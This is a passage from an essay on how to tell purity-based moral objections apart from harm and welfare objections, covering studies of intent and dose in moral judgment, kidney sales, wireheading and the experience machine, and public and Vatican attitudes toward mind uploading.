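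In a 2022 review, *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, Gray and three colleagues argued that purity is not a distinct basis for moral judgement. They counted about nine different things that psychologists had meant by it, from respecting God to not eating anything gross, and thought these shared only the lack of an obvious victim. The same criticism applies to the judge's sorting, which identifies purity objections by ruling out everything else. What remains after the five questions may well be a mixture of piety, loyalty, disgust and a sense of what is beneath a person. The judge can still use the label, but two people whose complaints fall under it may mean different things, and what satisfies one may not satisfy the other.

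More recently, Gray and Samuel Pratt reviewed research on morality across cultures and political camps, and traced many disagreements to different assumptions about who or what is vulnerable. For example, a believer who thinks God or the dead can be harmed sees a victim when a chapel is desecrated, while an atheist does not.

This may be correct as psychology, but it helps the judge less than it seems to. If damage to God, a soul or a holy book counts as harm, it is hard to imagine a moral judgement that would be evidence against the theory. Temkin made the same complaint about defenders of the Slogan who stretched "worse for someone" to cover every injustice. Gray's theory is also about what people perceive, so it could be true of every purity objection even if the perceived victim exists in only some cases.

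### Accidents and amounts

Some of the best evidence for separate systems comes from experiments in which people seem to judge impure acts and harmful acts by different rules. In 2011 Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe reported that good intentions excuse harm more than they excuse impurity. Their participants thought much better of someone who poisoned a cousin by accident than of someone who did it on purpose. It made less difference to them whether someone who slept with a long-lost sibling knew they were related.

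Sweetman and Newman (2020), in *Replicating different roles of intent across moral domains*, repeated one of these experiments with 400 people, five times the original number. They registered their method and analysis in advance. Each participant read one of four stories about a man called Sam and rated how wrong his action was, and 383 people remained after the planned exclusions. In both settings, participants rated the action less wrong when Sam acted in ignorance, and this reduction was considerably larger for poisoning than for incest. The difference between the two was slightly larger than in the original experiment (a partial eta squared, a measure of effect size, of 0.11 against 0.07).

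But the comparison rested on one harmful act, serving peanuts to an allergic cousin, and one impure act, incest with a long-lost sibling, which differ in many ways besides purity. Gray and Jonathan Keeney had shown in 2015 that impure acts in this literature tend to be weirder and less serious than the harmful ones. In 2020, Tom Kupfer and colleagues therefore wrote 14 closely matched pairs of everyday impure and harmful acts, such as farting in a full lift or pressing all its buttons just before getting out. Among 237 participants, they found no significant difference between the two kinds of act in how much intention mattered.

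Sweetman and McManus argue in *Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent* that this study was unlikely to find a small difference. In their simulations, 14 scenarios gave at most about a 25% chance of detecting one, however many people took part. They wrote 56 more scenarios, making 70, and tested them on 226 people. Participants judged harmful acts 1.31 standard deviations worse when done on purpose rather than by accident, and impure acts 1.04 worse. The difference of 0.27 was statistically significant and barely changed after adjusting for how weird people found each act. When Sweetman and McManus reanalysed the 2020 data with a statistical model better suited to rating scales, the difference was significant there too, though only just.

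So intention probably counts for a little less when people judge impurity, but it still counts for a great deal. Sweetman and McManus point out that a single moral system that works slightly differently for different acts could produce the same pattern. Their results also don't show that anyone condemns an act they believe is harmless, since the participants rated the impure acts as just as harmful as the others.

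The second difference is how much quantity matters. Joshua Rottman and Liane Young suggested in 2019 that a trace of impurity is enough to make an act wrong, whereas harm gets worse as it increases. They gave people pairs of acts that differed only in dose, such as throwing a small or a large rock at a farm animal, or eating a small or a large amount of a dead person's flesh. Wrongness ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose much more with dose for the harmful acts than for the impure ones.

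Adetula, Forscher and colleagues, in *The Evaluation of Harm and Purity Transgressions in Africans*, tested the idea at 12 sites in Burkina Faso, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Tanzania. They first reanalysed the American data with a stricter model, under which one original study's result was no longer significant, although the studies together still supported the same conclusion. The team then combined the 32 pairs of acts from two of those studies. In one pair, a person builds a tiny or a huge house on ground considered sacred, and in another, someone draws graffiti on two churches or on fifty.

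Of the 1,320 people recruited, 783 remained after exclusions. A higher dose again mattered less for impure acts than for harmful ones, by an estimated gap of about 4.6 points out of 100, compared with 7.7 in the reanalysed American data. The African participants also rated every kind of act as more wrong than the Americans had, which may have left less room at the top of the scale for a higher dose to raise the ratings.

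This supports asking whether a complaint grows with the number of beings involved, but also treating the answer with caution. A difference of a few points between averages across hundreds of people does not show whether one particular critic has purity in mind. The same caution applies to asking her whether an accident would have upset her as much.

### Opposition whatever the benefits

A more direct method is to ask people whether any benefit could change their minds. Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin did this in 2016 with genetically modified food. They counted people as absolutely opposed if they agreed that it should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and how small the risks. In a sample that matched the American population in age, gender and income, 64% opposed genetic modification, and 71% of these were absolutely opposed. The absolute opponents also found the thought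 of eating such food more disgusting than other people did.

Nearly half of Americans endorsed a ban regardless of consequences, but some of them may still have been worried about harm. To answer as intended, people had to suppose that the risks were small, and the students who read about Julie and Mark show how reluctant people are to accept assumptions like that. A woman who thinks modified maize will poison her children may tick the box because she doesn't believe the risks are small. Edward Royzman and several colleagues made a similar case in 2020, arguing that much of the opposition rests on expected consequences.

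A person can refuse every trade-off without objecting on grounds of purity. Many people would agree that slavery should be illegal whatever the benefits, because of what it does to the slaves. Absolute opposition shows that a person rejects all trade-offs, or says she does, but the judge has to ask a further question to learn whether her reason is purity or harm.

### What to ask the objector

Suppose a hospital begins to pay for kidneys and a critic says that this degrades the sellers. The judge should first ask the critic what is wrong with it and write down everything she says, before telling her about the hospital's aftercare or prices. People who have heard that there is no harm stop mentioning harm, and some stop mentioning other things as well. If she says it is just wrong, the judge should record that as an answer, because she may be stating a rule.

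Next the judge can describe the aftercare and ask whether she believes it works and what would convince her. If she doubts it, her objection is at least partly about welfare, and the judge should find out how the sellers fare. Repeating the assurance until she falls silent would not help. If she accepts that past sellers have stayed healthy, the judge can ask whether she thinks they were lucky. If she does, her complaint is about risk and calls for safeguards. She might also say that the practice will teach people to see the poor as a supply of spare parts. That is a prediction about harm to poor people in general, and the health of the first hundred sellers doesn't refute it.

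It also helps to ask about a case that has the supposed harm without the supposed degradation. People who give a kidney to a stranger run the same surgical risks as people who sell one. If someone who objects to kidney sales admires these donors, the danger of surgery can't be her whole objection. She might reply that donors choose freely and sellers are desperate. Whoever is judging the objection could then ask her about a well-off seller who wants a better car.

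The most useful question is what the hospital would have to change for the critic to withdraw her complaint. If she names a price, a waiting period and ten years of free treatment, she is worried about the sellers. If she says no arrangement would be acceptable, even one that made every seller live longer, concern for their health does not explain her objection. It may be about purity or about a right she thinks nobody can sell, and the questions about who is wronged are needed to tell which. She may find it hard to imagine what she would accept in such circumstances, so her response to an offer of real guarantees is better evidence than her answer about hypothetical ones.

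If the objector has no answer, the judge should let her go home and think. Two of the four students Royzman and colleagues interviewed changed their position after somebody calmly showed them that their answers conflicted, which suggests that a first response is not always settled.

The judge cannot tell from any of this whether her revulsion came before her fears for the sellers. It may well have, and she may have looked for victims afterwards. But whether people who sell a kidney fall ill doesn't depend on why she asked, and she can check it in medical records.

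## Wireheading

The wireheads in the distant region get their pleasure directly from their minds' reward systems. *Wireheading*, an article on whether the procedure might one day be sold to consumers, traces the name to Larry Niven's Known Space science fiction stories. The procedure began with a misplaced electrode at McGill University.

### Rats and patients with a button

In the early 1950s the psychologist James Olds was trying to stimulate an area of the rat midbrain that controls sleep. In his account, which HedWeb's *James Olds* reproduces, one electrode missed and landed in a different nerve pathway. The experimenters gave this rat's brain a mild shock whenever it entered one corner of its box, and it kept coming back. Later they withheld its food for 24 hours, put mash at both ends of a T-shaped platform and shocked its brain when it was halfway along the right arm. The rat always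 stopped there and never went on to the food.

In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions of rat brain*, Olds and Milner (1954) published their discovery that rats will press a lever to stimulate their own brains. One rat pressed it about once every five seconds. After the experimenter cut the current, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. Some of Olds's rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour, according to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*.

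At Tulane University, the psychiatrist Robert Heath put electrodes into the brains of severely ill mental patients and gave a few of them a button to stimulate themselves. One, known as B-19, was a 24-year-old whom Heath hoped to cure of depression and of his desire for men. According to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, B-19 stimulated himself about 1,500 times in one three-hour session and protested vigorously when it ended. Heath wrote that the current gave B-19 feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth. But according to the BBC's *The science of addiction*, B-19 expressed no delight, and Heath noted in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* that patients will press the button at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

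Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues described a worse case in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (1986), which Mind Hacks quotes at length in *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008). A 48-year-old woman could give herself erotic sensations through an electrode in her thalamus. At her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and her hygiene, and the finger she used to turn up the dial developed a chronic ulcer. She had frequent attacks of anxiety and became almost completely inactive. At times she begged others to limit her access to the device, but each time she soon demanded it back.

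Neuroscientists now distinguish wanting something from liking it, and most of these electrodes may have produced only wanting. In 1991 Kent Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated a brain region that rats will work to have stimulated. The rats ate at least four times as much as usual, but showed no more signs of enjoying sweet tastes and, if anything, more signs of disgust. In 2008 Thomas Schlaepfer and colleagues reported on depressed patients with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, close to where Heath had put his. Most could not tell whether the current was on. One remarked only that he had never seen Cologne Cathedral and planned to go, which he did the next day.

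So the famous cases may have involved little bliss. A device that leaves its user craving and anxious is bad for her on any theory of welfare, and a hedonist should object to it most strongly. That objection doesn't apply to a device that produces pleasure, or to Moorhouse and MacAskill's happiness machines, which would live in bliss from the start.

### Lost goods, waste and degradation

Even if the critic in the Milky Way accepts that the wireheads in the distant region are as happy as they seem, she may still have any of three complaints, which people usually don't distinguish.

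She may think the wireheads miss things that make a life go well, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement. This is a welfare objection, and it succeeds on an objective list theory. On a preference theory, it depends on whether the wireheads want those things, and on hedonism it fails. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble argues for hedonism from the principle that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects how that being's experience feels. On this principle, going without friendship does not harm a wirehead who never misses it.

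A critic may accept that the wireheads are well off but object that they are a waste, because the same matter and energy could have supported poets and explorers. If those resources could have fed people who are now hungry, this is an objection about those people's welfare. If they could only have produced different beings, nobody is worse off. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the same complaint can be made about the poets. If conscious experience is all that matters, a galaxy of poets is a tremendous waste of resources that could have supported happiness machines.

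A critic may also hold a purity objection, which is that the wirehead's life is degrading regardless of how good it is for the wirehead or how few resources it uses. She can test whether she holds this view by imagining a case without lost goods or wasted energy. Suppose there is a single wirehead, powered by sunlight that nobody else could ever use, who has friends, studies physics and feels constant joy because of the current in her head. A critic who objected only to the lost goods and wasted energy should have no complaint about this case, but one who thinks joy ought to be a response to something will still find the wirehead's condition degrading.

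### Nozick's argument

Philosophers have mostly argued about a related case, Robert Nozick's experience machine. In his 1974 version, the user came out every two years. In 1989 Nozick made the choice one for the rest of the user's life, and specified that friendly beings from another galaxy would supply machines to everybody, so nobody had to stay behind to help others.

Robert Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug into his experience machine, and many philosophers thought this refuted hedonism. Lorenzo Buscicchi's *The Experience Machine*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reconstructs the argument as follows. The machine offers more pleasure than life outside, so if pleasure were all that made a life go well, people thinking only of their own good should accept. Most of them refuse. The best explanation is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake, and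 the best explanation of that is that it is good for them. This is a better argument than inferring directly that reality is valuable because most people value it, since people can value the wrong things.

Even if the experience machine argument works, it does not settle whether wireheading is bad. The machine's user wrongly thinks she has written a novel, but a wirehead can know exactly where her pleasure comes from and need not be mistaken about anything. A post on the blog Hands and Cities lists details that experience machine stories often leave out, including whether the simulation contains other conscious people and how wrong the user is about the real world. Someone might refuse the machine because it would deceive her but have no objection to an electrode, while someone else might accept the machine for its simulated mountains and love affairs but expect an electrode to be boring.

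### Testing the argument

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's 1974 scenario to 79 students, and 84% refused to plug in. About a third of those who refused rejected part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Others could not put aside their responsibilities to their families, although Nozick had told readers to ignore them. Guido Löhr later found that philosophers were no better than other people at keeping to the story.

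De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed Nozick's thought experiment. He told undergraduates to imagine learning that their whole lives so far had been a simulation, then asked whether they wanted to unplug. He told one group that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and another that they were really millionaires in Monaco. If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, most should have wanted to unplug, at least for Monaco, but half of the Monaco group chose to stay. De Brigard concluded that people prefer whatever they already have, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. Basil Smith objected that the participants might reasonably have wanted to keep the people and places they knew.

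The reversed story is also biased, since it makes the machine the status quo. Weijers tried to avoid both biases. In his version, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and that nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened there. Participants had to choose what was best for Boris himself for the rest of his life. A small majority chose the machine, about 40 percentage points more than in Nozick's scenario. Intermediate versions suggest that removing distractions accounted for about 16 of those points and choosing for a stranger for about 12.

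Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, noticed that Boris would be much happier in the machine, so people could believe that reality is good for him and still think the extra pleasure outweighs it. Rowland therefore told 81 people that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of them chose reality. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, objected to comparisons of this kind because anyone who is not certain that hedonism is true should choose reality when it means no loss of happiness, in case it matters. Rowland's result therefore shows that people give reality some weight, but not how much.

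Two other studies come closer to wireheading. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with a pill that gives pleasant experiences without cutting the user off from the world. Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, described a future in which every sentient being is permanently connected to a device that produces a heroin-like high, with no simulated world. She asked participants at a Chinese university whether this was a good future that we should want to achieve.

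| Study | Choice or question | Share favouring the pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Plug in to Nozick's machine | 16% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or go to prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or be a millionaire in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | Boris: happier in the machine | 55% |
| Rowland | Boris: equally happy either way | 10% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Plug in to a machine | 29% |
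| Hindriks and Douven | Take a pill | 53% |
| Inglis | Everyone on a pure pleasure machine is a good future | 5% |

The results depend so heavily on the scenario that no single figure can measure how much people value reality. Status quo bias probably explains part of the refusal Nozick expected, and *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025) still emphasizes it, along with risk aversion. But status quo bias cannot easily explain why nine in ten of Rowland's participants chose reality for a man who had spent half his life on each side. The results best fit the view that contact with reality is one good among others and that enough pleasure can outweigh it. If that view is right, hedonism is false, but a wirehead's life might still be good.

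None of these researchers set out to measure revulsion, and some treated signs of it as errors. Some participants told Weijers that the experience machine seemed scary or unnatural, which he attributed to overactive imagination. Buscicchi considers this unfair, because the machine's artificiality was among Nozick's reasons for refusing it. People with a purity objection would give roughly the same reason.

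Inglis's participants may have pitied the beings on the machine, thought the future a waste or found it disgusting, and her question does not distinguish between these reactions. A better experiment would describe one wirehead and ask the same people whether her life is good for her, whether the resources could do more good elsewhere, and whether they would think less of her for living that way. Responses to the pill give some evidence that artificial pleasure does not repel most people as long as they stay in contact with reality.

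### Bliss that isn't tawdry

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends wireheading, up to a point, in his book *Deep Utopia*, which asks what people would do if technology had solved every practical problem. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he thinks the worst case in such a world is safe wireheading, because people who found nothing else to do could still live in perfect bliss. He also warns against dismissing it reflexively. People find wireheading gross because the nearest things they know are drugs and pornography, which are shallow. A good version might let someone walk through the woods at sunrise feeling what Einstein felt when he first glimpsed relativity. Engineers could also supply a sense of meaning, as MDMA already does for some people.

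*Wirehead Hedonism*, an older defence of wireheading, argues that the idea repels people because they associate it with rats. They think of rats as vermin, so they aren't happy for one that is frantically pressing a lever. Another defence, *Wireheading Done Right*, accepts that current methods have pitfalls and proposes a system for avoiding them.

These arguments work against a critic who is revolted because she pictures an addict. If her revulsion fades when she pictures the walk in the woods instead, she was objecting to squalor. But the walk doesn't include achievements such as discovering relativity, so the complaint about lost goods remains unanswered. The reviewer describes the remaining worry as a feeling that wireheading is cheating, and that the wirehead's happiness would be both mistaken and contemptible. These faults differ, because a wirehead whose happiness is mistaken may lack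 something worth having, while one whose happiness is contemptible has sunk beneath what a person should be.

The review also describes a stereotypical British aristocrat who walks his dog, drinks tea, reads Jane Austen and goes to bed. Nobody accuses him of wireheading, though he achieves hardly more than a wirehead does. A critic who approves of the aristocrat but condemns the wirehead can't be objecting to a lack of achievement. The critic might object that the wirehead lacks contact with the world, whereas the aristocrat enjoys real tea and a real dog. A critic with no such reason probably thinks the aristocrat's pleasures are dignified and the wirehead's are base.

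Prohibition could also be a serious mistake. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a broadly liberal society might ban the most valuable goods because people regard them as unnatural. If hedonism is true, engineered bliss could be one of them.

### Whether the wirehead's approval counts

A wirehead would presumably say that her life is wonderful. The critic can reply that the alteration produced this opinion, so it proves nothing.

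Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu discuss a related problem in *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa*. Stimulation might help a patient eat by creating or strengthening her desire for food, but she could want the food without liking it. A wirehead might likewise demand more current, as the woman with the dial did, because the device has made her want it. If so, her demands are not evidence that she enjoys it.

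If she does enjoy it, though, she is the best witness to how it feels, because the pleasure is real even if the device also makes her talkative about it. Her opinion that the pleasure was worth giving up her friends is less reliable if the device would have produced that opinion whatever she had given up. But her earlier opinion, that friends matter more, also had causes, and she formed it without knowing what the bliss was like. The judge could ask her again after the current has been off long enough for any craving to pass. She would then remember both lives, though probably neither perfectly.

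### An adult who chooses it

A 70-year-old widow with no dependants asks a clinic for an electrode that will keep her blissful until she dies. She tried one for a month, went six months without it, and decided she wants it back.

A woman who chooses wireheading benefits according to hedonism. She probably benefits on a preference theory too, because she is well informed and her wish has lasted. On an objective list theory, she may be worse off for giving up her friends and her piano, and her consent doesn't lessen that loss. The clinic could reduce it by giving her a device she can turn down when visitors come. If she had small children, they would be worse off, and her consent wouldn't answer a complaint on their behalf.

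Waste is a weak objection here. The electrode uses some electricity and a few hours of a surgeon's time, and anyone who condemns it for that should also condemn a long cruise. The remaining objection is that using the electrode is degrading. The judge might ask the critic about a dying man who presses a button to give himself morphine. If she doesn't object, she doesn't think it is degrading in itself to change a feeling by acting directly on the nervous system. She may answer that he is escaping pain, while the widow is seeking a thrill. She should then say whether she would still object if the widow were using the electrode to escape unbearable grief.

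### A being made that way

Someone in the distant region now builds a happiness machine. The machine has never had or wanted friends or a piano. Nobody could have asked for its consent before it existed.

The complaint about lost goods is now much harder to make on the being's behalf. If its makers could have given this same being the capacity for friendship and knowledge, an objective list theorist can say that they left it worse off. But if a mind built for friendship would have been a different mind, the happiness machine is no worse off, because it would not otherwise have existed. The same is true of the children of Parfit's spendthrift generation. If the machine's life is worth living, the critic can only say that the makers should have made someone else, which is a complaint about waste. That complaint gets stronger as the makers use more resources, for example by filling a galaxy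 with happiness machines.

It is also harder to say where the degradation lies, because the happiness machine, unlike the widow, never had another way of life to fall from. The critic might mean that its makers did something base, or that the life is unworthy of a mind however it came about. She can find out which by imagining a planet where creatures as intelligent as people evolved to lie in the sun in permanent bliss, with no friendships, projects or curiosity. If she finds them charming, she objects to what the makers of the happiness machine did. If they appal her as much as the machine does, she thinks the life itself is debased, and she would have reason to regret it even when nobody brought it about.

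## Mind uploading

Unlike a wirehead, who keeps her brain and changes what she feels, someone who uploads gives up her brain, and her mind, or a copy of it, runs on a computer. Critics disagree about whether uploading lets her escape death or kills her.

### How it would work

Nobody can upload a person's mind yet. The idea assumes that what a brain does depends on its cells, how they connect, and how each responds to signals from the others. Engineers who recorded all this in enough detail could write a program in which simulated cells pass signals as the real ones did. If it worked, the program would remember the person's childhood and make the same jokes. It would also need a robot body or simulated surroundings to have something to see and hear.

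Proposals differ in what happens to the original brain. In destructive uploading, technicians cut the brain into thin slices, photograph them and build the program from the images. Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018), in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, considered slicing the most realistic way to map a human brain's connections at the time. In gradual uploading, which they trace to a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, tiny machines replace all the neurons, one at a time. A non-destructive scanner would leave the brain intact, so the patient could go on living while the program ran separately.

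So far researchers have worked on brains much smaller than a human's. They have simulated a tiny worm's nervous system and used the simulation to move a robot. For mammals, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, described the state of the art as a "first draft" of the wiring of a mouse's neocortex.

### Whether she survives and whether anyone is there

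Suppose technicians slice and scan the brain of a healthy 40-year-old woman, and a voice from the computer then says the procedure went well. She may have moved into the computer, losing her body and perhaps little else. She may have died and been replaced by a new person with her memories, who gains a life while she loses decades of hers. Or she may have died and left a program that talks as she did but feels nothing.

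Philosophers disagree about whether a person survives uploading because they disagree about what a person is. Some think a person continues wherever her memories, character and plans continue, so a good enough upload is her. Others think she is a living animal, which dies when its brain is cut up for scanning. Non-destructive scanning is a problem for the first view, because the woman who goes home after the scan and the upload both have her memories, and two people can't both be her. Derek Parfit concluded from cases like this that identity is not what matters, and that having someone carry on her mental life may be about as good for her as surviving.

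Philosophers also disagree about whether an uploaded mind would be conscious. Functionalists hold that a mind depends on what the parts of a brain do, whatever they are made of. John Searle replied that we have no more reason to expect a simulated brain to think than to expect a simulated storm to make anyone wet. David Chalmers defended uploading by imagining a patient whose neurons are gradually replaced with artificial ones. If each artificial neuron does exactly what the old one did, she will go on saying that red looks as vivid as ever. If her experience were fading, she would be badly wrong about it while reasoning perfectly well, which Chalmers found hard to believe. Those who agree with Searle have to accept that this could happen, which is uncomfortable but not absurd.

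Asking the upload won't settle either dispute, since it would give the same answers in all three cases. A judge can check medical records to see whether kidney sellers fall ill, but she has no such records for uploading. The main welfare objections to uploading therefore depend on disputed metaphysics. They would disappear if somebody proved that the woman survives and feels as she did before, but proof of the opposite would make them overwhelming in the case of a healthy person. A critic would then hardly need to appeal to purity.

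Uploading is a gamble while it remains doubtful that the person survives it. Nicholas Agar argued in *Humanity's End* (2010) that people who upload risk losing everything to gain some improvements. That is a good reason for a healthy forty-year-old to decline, but a weak one for someone with a day to live, who risks only that day. A critic who objects equally strongly in both cases is probably not thinking mainly about death.

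### What a critic could still object to

Even if uploaded people survive and are conscious, whoever controls the computer could copy, pause or torture them. People who stay in their bodies may also do badly. According to ZENIT's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), a report on a Vatican document, Catholic theologians fear that technology will make unenhanced people obsolete and divide them from an "augmented" class. These objections concern harm and equality, and safeguards or wider access might answer them.

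The theologians of the International Theological Commission, which advises the Vatican, have other complaints that safeguards would not resolve. *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (March 2026) describes transhumanism as the belief that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits, including ageing and even death. It calls the movement's quest for immortality "a presumption that is both naive and arrogant". The commission criticizes transhumanism as a whole, but uploading is about the purest example of what it describes.

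Aleteia's *Where are you going, humanity?* (2026) reports that the commission sees transhumanism as a revival of Gnosticism, the ancient hope of escaping from matter into spirit. It complains that such thinkers "presume to liberate the human person from the body and from the material universe". The commission holds that a person is body and soul together. On this view, someone who uploads treats her body as a disposable container and insults what she is, even if she survives.

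A believer may also object that the soul stays behind, which restates in religious terms the doubt that the upload is the same person. A Vatican (2025) text on artificial intelligence supports a doubt of this kind. It says that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, and questions the presumption that the mind's activities can be broken down into digital steps. The soul gives the believer a separate objection only if she thinks that it does travel to the computer and that nobody should send it there. Laakasuo and Drosinou's team point out that many cultures have had rules about where souls may go, and that some let only specialists send them on journeys.

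Other critics accuse uploaders of taking God's place. The Vatican's theological commission holds that a person's dignity is "the result of a free gift that precedes us", and it distrusts the dream of using technology to create ourselves. *Vatican theological commission warns of replacing God*, by Mares, quotes its warning that people who treat nature as mere material "no longer manifest the glory of the Creator, but replace Him". Pope Leo XIV (2026) opens *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on the human person in the age of AI, with the danger of building a new Tower of Babel.

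Surgeons also treat bodies as material to some extent, yet the commission welcomes medicine. It says people should neither rely blindly on technology nor resign themselves to every limitation. This standard is better for judging people's attitudes than for judging particular procedures. Under it, the commission might condemn a man who uploads to live forever, but leave open the case of a man who wants a few more years to bring up his daughter.

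Part of the religious case may also be about welfare. The commission believes that people find fulfilment in communion with God, a gift they can't manufacture. If so, a man who spends eternity on a computer may miss the best thing that could happen to him. He would be worse off under an objective list theory that includes communion with God, and this welfare objection depends on whether the theology is true.

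Finally, a critic may object to people leaving the human species. The commission criticizes posthumanists, who go further than transhumanists, for doubting that the human form "deserves to be preserved because it carries a universally valid meaning". Agar argued on secular grounds that some experiences have a value for humans that they may not have for radically altered successors, so people who change too much lose things they have good reason to care about. That is largely a claim about what is good for the person who changes. A critic who doesn't rely on it can ask whether she would still object if half of humanity uploaded and the other half stayed as they were. If she wouldn't, she is worried about extinction, and her objection is closer to regret for a dying language than to a charge of defilement.

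Religious people don't all object. The Mormon Transhumanist Association is one of the older groups that advocate uploading.

### Who condemns it

Laakasuo, Drosinou and their colleagues studied what people think of mind uploading in four studies with 952 participants, beginning with an online pilot of 268 Americans. Participants read versions of a story about a scientist who uploads himself. In the original version, he injects himself with tiny machines, which replace his neurons one by one and copy each onto a computer. His body falls limp and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants rated about ten statements, such as "What the scientist did should be illegal", mostly on a 1-to-7 scale of agreement, and the researchers averaged the answers.

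Participants also completed questionnaires about themselves. One, based on moral foundations theory, measured how much they cared about purity, partly by asking whether chastity is an important virtue. In another, they rated how disgusting they found things such as overhearing strangers having sex. The table shows how much condemnation rose or fell with each extra point on these seven-point scales, with the other measures in the final model held constant.

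| Participants | Purity | Sexual disgust | Interest in science fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 268 Americans online | +0.25 | Not in the model | −0.10 |
| 160 visitors to a Finnish library | +0.23 | Not in the model | −0.24 |
| 221 visitors to the same library | +0.27 | +0.20 | −0.29 |
| 303 Finnish students online | +0.14 | +0.17 | −0.21 |

The pattern is consistent but modest. Participants who scored two points higher on purity were about half a point more condemning in the first three studies, and the difference was smaller in the last. The best models explained about a third of the variation between people. Most participants did not seem revolted. When asked how disgusting or dirty the scientist's actions were, participants gave average ratings of 2.9 out of 7 in the pilot and 2.7 in the second library study. Fear of germs made no detectable difference.

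Americans who were more religious condemned uploading more strongly, even after the researchers controlled for purity. In the first Finnish sample, religiosity no longer predicted condemnation once they controlled for moral foundations scores. The researchers suggest that the results differ because religion means something different in a secular country. But the Finnish estimate comes from only 160 people, and its margin of error includes the American figure, so the two countries may not differ at all.

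In the first library study, it made no significant difference whether the scientist moved into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. In the second, he swallowed a capsule instead of using a needle, in case the needle had put people off. His heart stopped in one version of the story and kept beating in the other, and half the participants also read how he felt afterwards. Neither detail made a difference. The researchers concluded that people don't see uploading as dying, but their experiment can't show this, because the scientist's brain activity stopped in both versions, and many people would call that death even if his heart kept beating.

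Their other evidence is a short questionnaire about suicide. They report that people who condemn suicide approve of uploading more. But all four statements they list favour suicide in some circumstances, for example "People should have the right to take their own lives", and they say that higher scores mean more approval of suicide. If that description is right, they have their finding backwards, and people who *accept* suicide approved of uploading more. We would expect this if some participants thought the scientist was killing himself. The link weakened once the researchers added the moral foundations scores.

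Scores for caring about harm predicted condemnation in both library studies, about as strongly as purity did. The researchers dismissed this as probably a false positive because it did not appear in the pilot or the student study. They may be right, but a link found in two of four studies should not be ignored when asking whether a fear of harm underlies purity objections.

### A larger sample

Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, gave almost the same story to 1,007 native English speakers. Sexual disgust again went with disapproval (r = −0.32), even after they controlled for political conservatism. Laakasuo told Dolan (2021), in *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, that his team had found the link repeatedly but could not "make heads or tails" of it.

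People who found it acceptable to kill one person to save several, the study's measure of utilitarian preferences, approved of uploading more (a correlation of 0.26). So did people with Machiavellian traits, who agree with statements such as "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way" (0.18). The team had predicted that psychopathy would matter, but that link did not hold up, and they turned to Machiavellianism afterwards. They think the result supports a worry among AI safety researchers that callous people will upload first and use their new powers against everyone else. However, a correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3% of the variation, and approving of a scientist in a story is not the same as wanting to upload first. Manipulative people's approval also doesn't make uploading a bad idea.

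The 2023 paper uses the same 1,007 people, so it does not independently confirm the 2021 results. Average approval, out of 7, was 4.58 among those who believed that death is the end, 4.21 among the uncertain and 3.91 among believers in an afterlife, so even the believers were close to the middle of the scale. Approval was also lower among people with a stronger sense of "existential mattering", the feeling that one's life is significant (a correlation of −0.19), whether or not they believed in an afterlife. Laakasuo, Sundvall and their colleagues suggest that such people may expect to leave a legacy and have less use for being uploaded to a computer, or may regard the body as divine, but can't choose between the two explanations.

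None of these studies shows why anyone condemned the scientist. A woman who values chastity would have the same purity score whether she objects because she thinks he has profaned his body or because she thinks he is dead. Beliefs about the soul might also shape both her purity score and her opinion of uploading, without either causing the other. The story says that he wakes up, but participants may not have believed it, just as students didn't believe that nobody came to harm in the story of Julie and Mark. A better study would ask participants whether they think the scientist survived and compare those who do with those who don't. The 2023 paper recommends that future stories rule out death, which would help if readers believed them.

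### A sister who calls it suicide

Daniel is 68 and healthy. He books a gradual upload, and his sister Ruth tells him it is suicide. Even if the upload kills him, it isn't strictly suicide, because he expects to wake up, just as a parachutist expects the parachute to open. But Ruth means that he will die, and that is a welfare objection of the most serious kind.

If Ruth becomes convinced that people survive the procedure, she should stop calling it suicide. She can still say Daniel took a terrible risk if he went ahead before anyone knew he would survive, but she can't say that about the next patient. She may also miss having a brother she can hug, which is a real loss to her.

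If she still thinks uploading is wrong, she should say why. She might answer that the thing in the computer isn't really Daniel. In that case she was never convinced that he survived, and the judge has to return to that question. She might say that he treated his body as something to throw away. The judge could then ask what she thinks of cremation, or of a woman with a mechanical heart and two artificial legs. If neither bothers her, she needs to explain why replacing a brain is different.

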